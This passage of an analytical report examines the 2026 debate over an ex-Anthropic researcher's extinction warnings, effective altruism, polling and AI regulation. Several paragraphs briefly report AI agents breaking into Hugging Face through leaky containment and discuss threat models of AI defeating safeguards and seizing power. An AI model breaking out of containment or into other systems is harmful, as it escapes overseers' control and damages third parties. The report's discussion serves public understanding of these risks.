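Coxon's biography gives a better reason to question his independence. The profile reports that at school in Oxford, years before he worked for an AI company, he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. By paddo's account, he left before receiving any of his Anthropic shares, which suggests he was sincere. But someone who already believed Bostrom might resign in protest whether or not he saw anything alarming at work.

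Suppose such a person would resign 30% of the time if AI were that dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. A listener who had thought the danger 10% likely should then raise that estimate only to about 14% when he resigns. These numbers are invented, but they show why a resignation that involves sacrifice can be strong evidence that someone believes AI is that dangerous but only weak evidence that he is right.

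Ball thought journalists had asked too little about where the claims came from. He found it odd that the resignation of a "junior researcher" had started the argument, and complained that reporters assumed the people making the technology must know best. He quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He believed the industry had spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warnings of doom reinforce the myth by making the inventions seem more powerful.

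Ball and Bender are right that building a model does not make someone an expert on the end of humanity. But the word "junior" adds little to the argument. Ball mentions the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Seniority is irrelevant if working in the industry doesn't qualify people to make the forecast, and if it does, Hinton is senior. Ball also says the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing and not the numbers. Better framing could help readers see which other dangers deserve attention, but it could not help them judge whether this one is real.

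### What Coxon was in a position to know

Marcus separates the statements Coxon was qualified to make from those he wasn't, and wishes the media did so more often. The posts make claims about what colleagues believe, how the companies behave, what AI will soon do, and what people should do about it.

Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, which outsiders could hardly have observed. Hubinger and the others then supported him publicly. Marcus thinks the fear is misplaced but accepts that it is common at the two companies, though presumably not universal. We can't tell from the replies how common it is, because people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to write than people who didn't. An anonymous survey of each company's staff would measure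 this better.

Coxon's claim about the companies' behaviour was narrower than many summaries of it. As Stanciuc explains, Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, not fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Amodei partly agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race driven by commercial incentives can make the risks more acute, and that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed. Anthropic said in its official statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Investigators could test both accounts by comparing the company's planned safety tests with those it finished before each release, and by asking who could have delayed a release and whether anyone did.

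Coxon's predictions about AI were less well supported. He said that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything", and able to acquire real power and resources. A pretraining researcher does see new models early, and industry insiders have a fairly good record of predicting AI progress. The summer's break-ins also gave some support to the hacking prediction, though they fell far short of showing that AI could hack "anything".

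In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an essay on reporting the story, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) separates the arrival of dangerous AI abilities by 2030 from the further steps that human extinction would require: their use, the failure of safeguards and the death of everyone. He warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities for each step, because the steps may depend on one another.

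Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI able to do enormous damage exists by 2030, a 20% chance that it then defeats all safeguards, and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone, not just some people. The overall chance that everyone dies is 1%. But if such AI arrives early because progress has been much faster than anyone prepared for, the later two steps become more likely. If their chances rise to 40% and 30%, the overall chance is 6%. Coxon's work on pretraining might help him estimate the first of these invented figures, but it would not help him much with the other two, which account for the whole difference between 1% and 6%.

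Marcus thinks the last step is the main gap in the argument. He grants that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day, but he has never seen anyone from Coxon's side explain convincingly how such a machine, even one that wanted power, would kill every human being. He also says they know nothing about how wars work. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but its absence doesn't justify the confidence of his title, since Marcus is not a military specialist either. In the title, he also denies more than Coxon asserted. Coxon said only that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and even someone who put the chance at 10% would expect humanity to survive.

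Amodei has a different objection to estimates like Hubinger's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a figure such as 10% means little until the speaker says what they expect developers and governments to do. The risk might be 10% if the race continues and much less if it slows.

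Coxon's opinions about what to do also drew criticism. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of how people should respond. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, but only in one sentence of a post, and he had not developed it into a policy. Whether a ban would work depends on enforcement, foreign competitors and the drawbacks of delay, and he had no special knowledge of any of these.

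He also wrote that the final stage of the race should not start "from a private company's Slack", its workplace messaging service. This is a judgement about who has the right to decide, and he was as entitled to make it as anyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same question about Amodei. Karpf agrees that companies racing for customers and investors will produce bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would benefit the leader. That is a reason to have someone else write the terms, but not a reason to reject a slowdown.

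### The campaign against effective altruism

In the week after the posts, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism (EA), a movement that many Americans had never heard of and that had paid for much of the research on AI safety. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted rules that would handicap the United States against China. Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

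Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, made the case at greater length in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press on 14 September (Sankar, 2026). He calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and says that its ideas and money run through the institutions that build AI and those that seek to govern it. He also says that its supporters want to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology. He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. On this view, a wealthy, unelected network is steering public policy while the public mistakes its members for independent experts.

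Parts of this are true. An EA-linked foundation reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though Amodei has denied being an effective altruist. Such ties make agreement among these people weaker evidence than it looks. Voters also have good reason to ask who funds the people advising their representatives. Researchers could publish their grants, and Palantir and Nvidia could publish what they spend to influence AI policy.

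Sankar's charge that nobody elected these people is also fair, but it applies more widely than he suggests, including to the heads of the AI companies and to Sankar himself. Coxon had complained that people at Anthropic thought no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. That is close to Sankar's description of a vanguard, and Coxon gave it as a reason for leaving. Sanders and Casar, however, were elected, and their bill would need the votes of other elected politicians.

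The funding doesn't show that the warnings are false, and it doesn't explain all the support for them. For example, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety the same week Coxon resigned. Sankar also mentions that effective altruists care about shrimp welfare, which might make readers laugh but has no bearing on whether companies can control their models.

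Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, attacked the same movement from inside the field. In an October interview with Fortune, summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He called EA "super toxic" and Amodei deluded, and said that paranoia among EA's followers in AI companies led to bad decisions. LeCun has an interest too, since he runs a company in Paris that is building a different kind of AI.

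LeCun's most useful remarks were about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said it was "totally preventable" because the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, and the closed environments meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Security specialists can check these claims against the records. Even if he is right, a worried researcher could answer that a system that breaks into another company while following its instructions is still dangerous, especially if leading companies keep building leaky environments.

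Other critics accused EA of being too friendly to the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies and are too willing to let AI take over from people. Sankar has the opposite fear, that EA will hold the industry back. Both could find evidence, because EA's supporters include people who work for AI companies and people who want to restrict them. A critic who treats EA as a single actor with a single plan has to ignore one of those groups.

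Critics mainly replied that the administration was changing the subject. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the attacks as a way to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI before it could lead to laws. Effective altruists make an easy target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Voters who worry about AI may not resemble effective altruists or have heard of them, and a politician who discusses only the movement doesn't have to address those voters' concerns.

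The reply is right about what the campaign left out, but it too is an argument about motives. The administration could have believed its own case, because the article also reports that officials feared losing ground to China and seeing the stock market fall.

### Looking for a reliable narrator

People who distrusted both sides had trouble finding anyone to believe. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) describes waiting to appear on the BBC while it played clips of Altman, Huang and Sanders, none of whom seemed credible to him. He recalls that when an interviewer once asked Altman why people should trust him, Altman answered that they shouldn't.

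On 10 September, Josh Marshall, who founded the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, recommended Marcus as a respected and knowledgeable sceptic in the site's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. In a later article there, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he explains that he had written about the strange ideas of the people behind the warnings, and a friend had replied that strange people can still be right. Marshall agreed, but by October he still did not know whom to trust instead.

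The friend sent him a report from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. Marshall liked its proposals to make sure new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them widely, and to give public institutions a say. Then he read the footnotes, which overwhelmingly cited work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, or by institutes close to them. He had already decided not to trust these people, and he described the problem as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

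Marshall had found real evidence for part of Sankar's complaint. A reader who treats RAND as a second, independent source may be counting the first source twice. But a report might cite Bostrom only for a definition of existential risk, which is harmless. If it cites him for the claim that such a risk is likely, that claim needs support from somewhere else. Marshall would have to check which claims depended on those footnotes before he could say how much they weakened the report.

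He also needed a narrator such as Bostrom less than he thought. The proposals seemed obvious to him because governments already control munitions, nuclear power and some kinds of cryptography. He could support public oversight without knowing the probability of extinction, but he would need much better evidence about it to decide on something as costly as the pause in Sanders's bill.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, uses drone regulation to illustrate what kind of expert to trust. He imagines a country that barely regulates drones and gives almost all its money for the subject to recent graduates and drone bloggers, who study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. In reality, experienced aviation specialists spent years studying how drones might hit airliners or fall on people's heads.

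The joke works because nobody has seen a dog grow thumbs, but AI agents had already broken into a company's computers. People with the habits Greenwood admires could investigate that break-in, starting with the records. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily gave outside researchers access to information about the attack and published more detail than the law required. Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which readers can take into account while still checking what he says about OpenAI.

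### What the posts changed

The posts changed what people were talking about. They put Coxon on national television, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called them "scary as hell". It is harder to show that they changed policy, because much of what followed had begun before Coxon resigned.

Calls for a slowdown came before the posts. A comment in *DW11's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, describes an open letter from that summer in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. On 31 August, eight days before the posts, Newton wrote that the industry was "begging for a slowdown".

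Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which placed it "just days after" an employee had quit. The phrase gives the order of events, though readers may take it as an explanation. Amodei writes that he had become convinced over the previous few months, partly because of how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He could have written the 3,800 words in four days or already had a draft. Coxon may have affected when he published it. Amodei's remark on CNN about agreeing with Coxon is the only part of his response that clearly depended on the posts.

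It is also unclear whether the posts led to the bill. Sanders promised it the day after they appeared and presented it two weeks later, but paddo writes that Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI, and two weeks would be very little time to design a new federal department. The posts gave Sanders a vivid argument and a larger audience, and may have made it easier for employees to endorse the bill by name. But Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill had not become law by early December.

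The administration's campaign also had more than one possible trigger. Scribner links it to several prominent calls for a slowdown, including Coxon's and Amodei's. Sanders's office could settle part of the question by publishing the dates of its drafts, and Anthropic could do the same for Amodei's essay.

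## Do attacks on experts and appeals to experts change minds?

We can't tell from the public argument whether the attacks on Jacob Coxon's record in September 2026 changed any minds, because we don't know what people would have thought without them. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving similar people different information and comparing their responses. They may measure what people believe about a danger, how much they trust the speaker, or which policies they support, and a remark can change one of these without changing the others. Many of the best experiments are about climate change or medicine, where experts often agree far more than they do about AI catastrophe.

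### Who looks like an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 American adults whether the fictional author of a book on climate change was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. All participants saw the same credentials, including a professorship at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. But some read an excerpt in which he called climate change a serious and established risk, while others read one in which he said the evidence was unsettled.

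Their answers depended heavily on his conclusion. Pacific Standard calls the two main groups left and right, though Kahan and his colleagues sorted people by their attitudes to equality and individualism. When the author warned of high risk, 87% of people on the left accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% on the right. When he played down the risk, 86% on the right and 47% on the left did. The pattern was similar for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed guns.

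Some of this apparent bias could be reasonable. Suppose a listener is 90% sure a danger is real, and thinks a scientist is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss. If he says the danger is real, she should raise her estimate that he is reliable from 50% to 62%. If he denies it, she should lower it to 26%. A listener who is 90% sure there is no danger would reach the opposite verdicts by the same rule. Whether either listener is biased depends on how they became so sure, which the experiment did not test. It measured trust in the speaker, not whether he changed anyone's mind about the climate.

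Americans may judge AI experts less by party, because they have had less time to take sides on AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. But the result still suggests that people who already feared AI would have considered Coxon more qualified than other people would, whatever his critics said about his six weeks at Anthropic.

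### Attacks on motive and on competence

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared different ways of attacking a scientist. Participants read claims on unfamiliar or invented topics, so that few would have firm opinions. One claim, attributed to Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma, was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants saw only the claim, and others also read a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. Everyone then rated the claim on a six-point scale. The first experiment used 439 students, and the second used 199 adults from 39 American states.

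| What participants read about the scientist | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He fabricated data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data for an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The company that benefits had paid him | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
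| Colleagues think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A conflict of interest did as much damage as a flaw in the study itself. The attacks on the scientist's education and competence had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty than ability. Participants also reacted about as strongly to fraud in an earlier paper as to fraud in the study behind the claim, although only the latter removes evidence for the claim.

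If the same holds for AI, "they profit from it" should do more damage than "not a real AI researcher". But the experiment's attack on education was milder than pointing out that Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree at all. Dr. Martinez still had a doctorate and a university post, so a listener could reasonably ignore where he had studied. The conflict of interest was also unusually simple, since the company that paid Dr. Martinez made the product he praised. The experiment doesn't show how listeners react when the speaker's motive is less clear, as when the head of an AI company warns about AI.

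Attacks on someone's authority may also reflect less badly on the attacker than other personal attacks do. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. Participants found personal attacks less unreasonable when the attacker seemed to be questioning the other person's claim to authority. "She is not an AI researcher" sounds like that kind of challenge, so a politician may be able to say it without seeming rude. Neither set of experiments measured whether such a remark keeps anyone off a witness list.

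### Telling people that experts agree

An appeal to experts is usually stronger when it cites many of them. In a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Those participants raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called perceived agreement a "gateway belief". In their account, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real and more worried about it, and then more willing to support public action.

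Kahan objected in 2017 that the message had hardly changed people's beliefs or their support for action compared with the control group. He argued that the statistical model could not establish the rest of the chain, from perceived agreement to belief to support for action. People who think scientists agree also tend to believe in climate change, but the belief could come first, and they may then assume that scientists share it. In 2019 van der Linden's team published a replication with 6,301 people, which again found the clearest effect on perceived agreement and smaller effects further along the chain.

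A 2022 meta-analysis by the psychologist Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations (a unit for how widely answers vary), so the average person who saw it gave a higher estimate than about 71% of those who had not. It raised belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it believed them more strongly than about 55% of those who had not.

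In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of the climate message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 and beliefs about climate change by between 0.06 and 0.10, but it did not directly increase support for public action. It worked better on people who leaned right or trusted climate scientists less. That counts against the fear, encouraged by Kahan's earlier work, that such messages would push the two sides further apart.

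Small effects on support for a policy are hard to detect. If a message raises belief by 0.12 standard deviations, and support rises half as much, then support rises by 0.06. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. So van der Linden could be right that messages raise support by raising belief, even if Kahan was right that a single message does little to raise it.

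Consensus messages are less useful for AI, because experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, but that figure does not represent a consensus. Consensus messages would work better for narrower claims, for example that current AI systems sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.

Journalists can also hide agreement among experts. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in 2016 by telling people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling nearly unanimous questions from divided ones, even though they had seen the numbers. This false balance is likely to affect AI reporting wherever one side has very few experts. But experts are divided on the risk of extinction from AI, so a broadcaster who invites one worried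 researcher and one sceptic to discuss it isn't necessarily creating false balance.

### What scientists lose by taking sides

Many scientists fear that they will lose credibility if they recommend a policy. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this happens by showing 1,235 Americans Facebook posts from a fictional climate scientist. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, described the risks, discussed possible solutions, called for action in general, supported limits on carbon emissions from coal plants, or supported building more nuclear plants. Only the post in favour of nuclear plants lowered his credibility.

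So advocacy did not by itself damage the scientist's credibility, but advocating nuclear power did. Kotcher's experiment can't show why. Participants may have disliked the policy or been surprised to hear it from a climate scientist. AI researchers might likewise lose little credibility by asking for safety tests and more by asking for a long ban, but that is a guess based on a study about a climate scientist. The experiment also tested only a single post, so it can't show how years of campaigning would affect a scientist's reputation.

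### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Experiments have tested one of the best-known complaints about AI safety researchers, that stories about extinction draw attention away from bias, job losses and other present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or promoted its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

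This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, because the experiments were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. People do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. But reading headlines for a few minutes differs from following the news for years, and institutions do have fixed resources. A committee that can hold only ten hearings a year and devotes four to extinction has six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

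To show that distraction happens in institutions, researchers would also have to rule out other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush to develop AI made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, that money would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. A better test would compare grants and hearings on present harms before and after officials took up the subject of extinction, in countries where they did so at different times.

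Headlines about catastrophe may also do little to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This fits the headline experiments, since someone can become more worried about extinction and still be more willing to sign a petition about her child's school.

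Describing a real incident may make catastrophic AI risk easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on focus groups in which researchers first discussed people's current concerns about AI and then raised catastrophic risks. The researchers had not expected to need an example of actual harm, but found that giving one made a real difference to whether people thought such risks were plausible. When the researchers described the break-in at Hugging Face, participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the researchers had acknowledged in their script that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so the effect of a real example is a useful hypothesis more than a finding.

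### Changing the messenger

These AI studies varied the message, but testing how much the speaker matters requires keeping the words the same and changing who says them. Zhang (2026), in *Data for* *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, published data from an experiment of this kind in China. In April 2026, 635 adults each received information from one of six sources: AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. The information made AI's risks visible to only some participants. The measures included trust in AI, trust in science, fear of AI and the credibility of the information.

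With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between sources, of about 0.39 standard deviations or more. A typical consensus message moves beliefs by less than a third of that. Results from China also might not apply to the United States, since people in the two countries may feel differently about their governments and companies.

Researchers could test the September argument by attributing the same warning to an AI company's chief executive, a former employee, a university professor and a senator. They would then ask participants separately how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the speaker, and whether they support a particular law. Detecting a difference of 0.12 between any two speakers would require about 1,100 participants per speaker, or 4,400 in total. Some participants could also read an attack on the speaker's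 motives or qualifications, to test whether the pattern in the foot-powder experiment holds for a subject people have heard of.

### Where the public and AI experts differ

The public does not simply adopt the views of the people who build AI. For its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

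Pew found its experts among people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. They mostly represent people who research or build AI, so the survey can't show how far the public differs from labour economists or security specialists. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports an earlier, smaller survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters about 18 risks, from bias to extinction. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and wanted slower development.

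The two groups were much closer on regulation. In Pew's survey, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. So people who disagree about how good AI will be can still want similar things from lawmakers.

### Opinion after September 2026

Pollsters can show that opinion has changed only by repeating a question in the same words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had been 55% in March, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So the large rise came before Coxon's posts, and the figure changed little between March and September. But the question was about daily life, and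 someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

The results of these polls depend heavily on wording. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. These figures are close to Pew's results from 2024. But Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that in an October survey of 5,273 people, more Americans than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Young adults drove a rise in concern about the environment and education, which Coxon's warning was not about.

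Some opinions were already changing before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed close to 40%. People seem to have changed their minds about local data centres without changing their general view of AI.

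Polls taken after the posts found clear differences between the parties, but a similar gap had already appeared in the spring.

| Poll (2026) | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
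| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The September figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which describes a survey of 2,140 adults. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. But that survey counted anyone who saw even moderate risk, while YouGov counted only people who called the risks very serious. Republicans and Democrats could have agreed in July that AI is risky and still differed in how strongly they felt about it. The polls therefore don't show that the administration's campaign against effective altruism divided the parties, though they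 can't rule out a small effect.

Few Americans trust the people who lead AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, and 24% had at least some. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August, before the September argument, that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Politicians do little better. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

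Even so, many people share a fear that some of these company leaders have expressed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% must have both distrusted them and shared this concern. More people worried most about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), which fits with the finding that stories about existential risk don't make people worry less about other risks.

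Support for regulation is even wider. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 13% of Americans support such standards but are not concerned about human survival. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. At least 60% of Americans both distrust the leaders of AI companies and support independent standards, and some of them may support the standards because of that distrust.

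## Who has been given a seat when AI rules are written?

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and officials decide whom to consult when writing them. They have tried closed meetings with chief executives, open calls for applicants, and panels of scientists nominated by governments. In California, a public dispute between famous scientists led to a veto and, a year later, a law.

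### From a veto to a law in California

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, it would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm.

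Both sides had eminent supporters. Wiener's office issued a press release describing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who backed the bill, as the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the modern AI boom, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models openly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, also opposed it.

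Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill. She said many members of Congress considered it "well-intentioned but ill informed". That was an odd thing to say about the bill's technical basis, since Hinton and Bengio supported it. But the dispute was only partly about whether future models could be dangerous. Li objected mostly to the burdens on researchers and small companies, and she had relevant experience as a professor and the founder of a start-up.

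Lawmakers could have checked her objections without deciding which scientist was more eminent. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener answered that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a large model or $10 million adapting one. Lawmakers could have counted the companies above those thresholds, then asked how the rules would affect smaller developers who relied on their models.

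Some of the people involved also had money at stake. Li's start-up had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, had helped found a company that tests AI systems. He gave up his shares after critics objected.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists Elon Musk among the supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress among the opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

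Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Newsom agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. That is a reason to cover more models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones need no safety plan. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he also rejected the idea that there was "no problem here to solve" and mentioned risk analyses state agencies were already carrying out.

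Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics led by Li, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Chayes, and former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He had chosen one of the bill's best-known opponents and none of its best-known supporters.

The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. It also advised officials to use simulations and historical comparisons as evidence rather than wait for a disaster. One of its comparisons was with tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about smoking. Li's opposition to a particular bill was a poor guide to what she would recommend in its place.

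Wiener used the report in drafting SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. It also doesn't require outside audits, although the expert group had recommended independent checks and an earlier version of the bill would eventually have required audits. So the group's advice gave the two politicians a text they could both accept, but it did not determine which provisions the legislature kept.

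We can't tell how much the scientists' disagreement affected the veto. Newsom also heard from companies and from members of his own party, and might have rejected the bill even if Li had supported it.

### Meetings by invitation

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The first had 22 guests, half of them current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. The others included civil rights advocates, the heads of a teachers' union and the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), and researchers such as Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems.

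The protests were mainly about secrecy and the companies' prominence. Reporters could not attend, and the senators in the audience could not question the guests openly. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the closed doors, and Senator Josh Hawley called the meeting a giant cocktail party for big tech. Schumer wanted the guests to speak frankly and the senators to learn, which was a reasonable aim at the start. But an executive who says in private that a rule would be impossible to follow never has to defend that claim against someone who has followed a similar rule.

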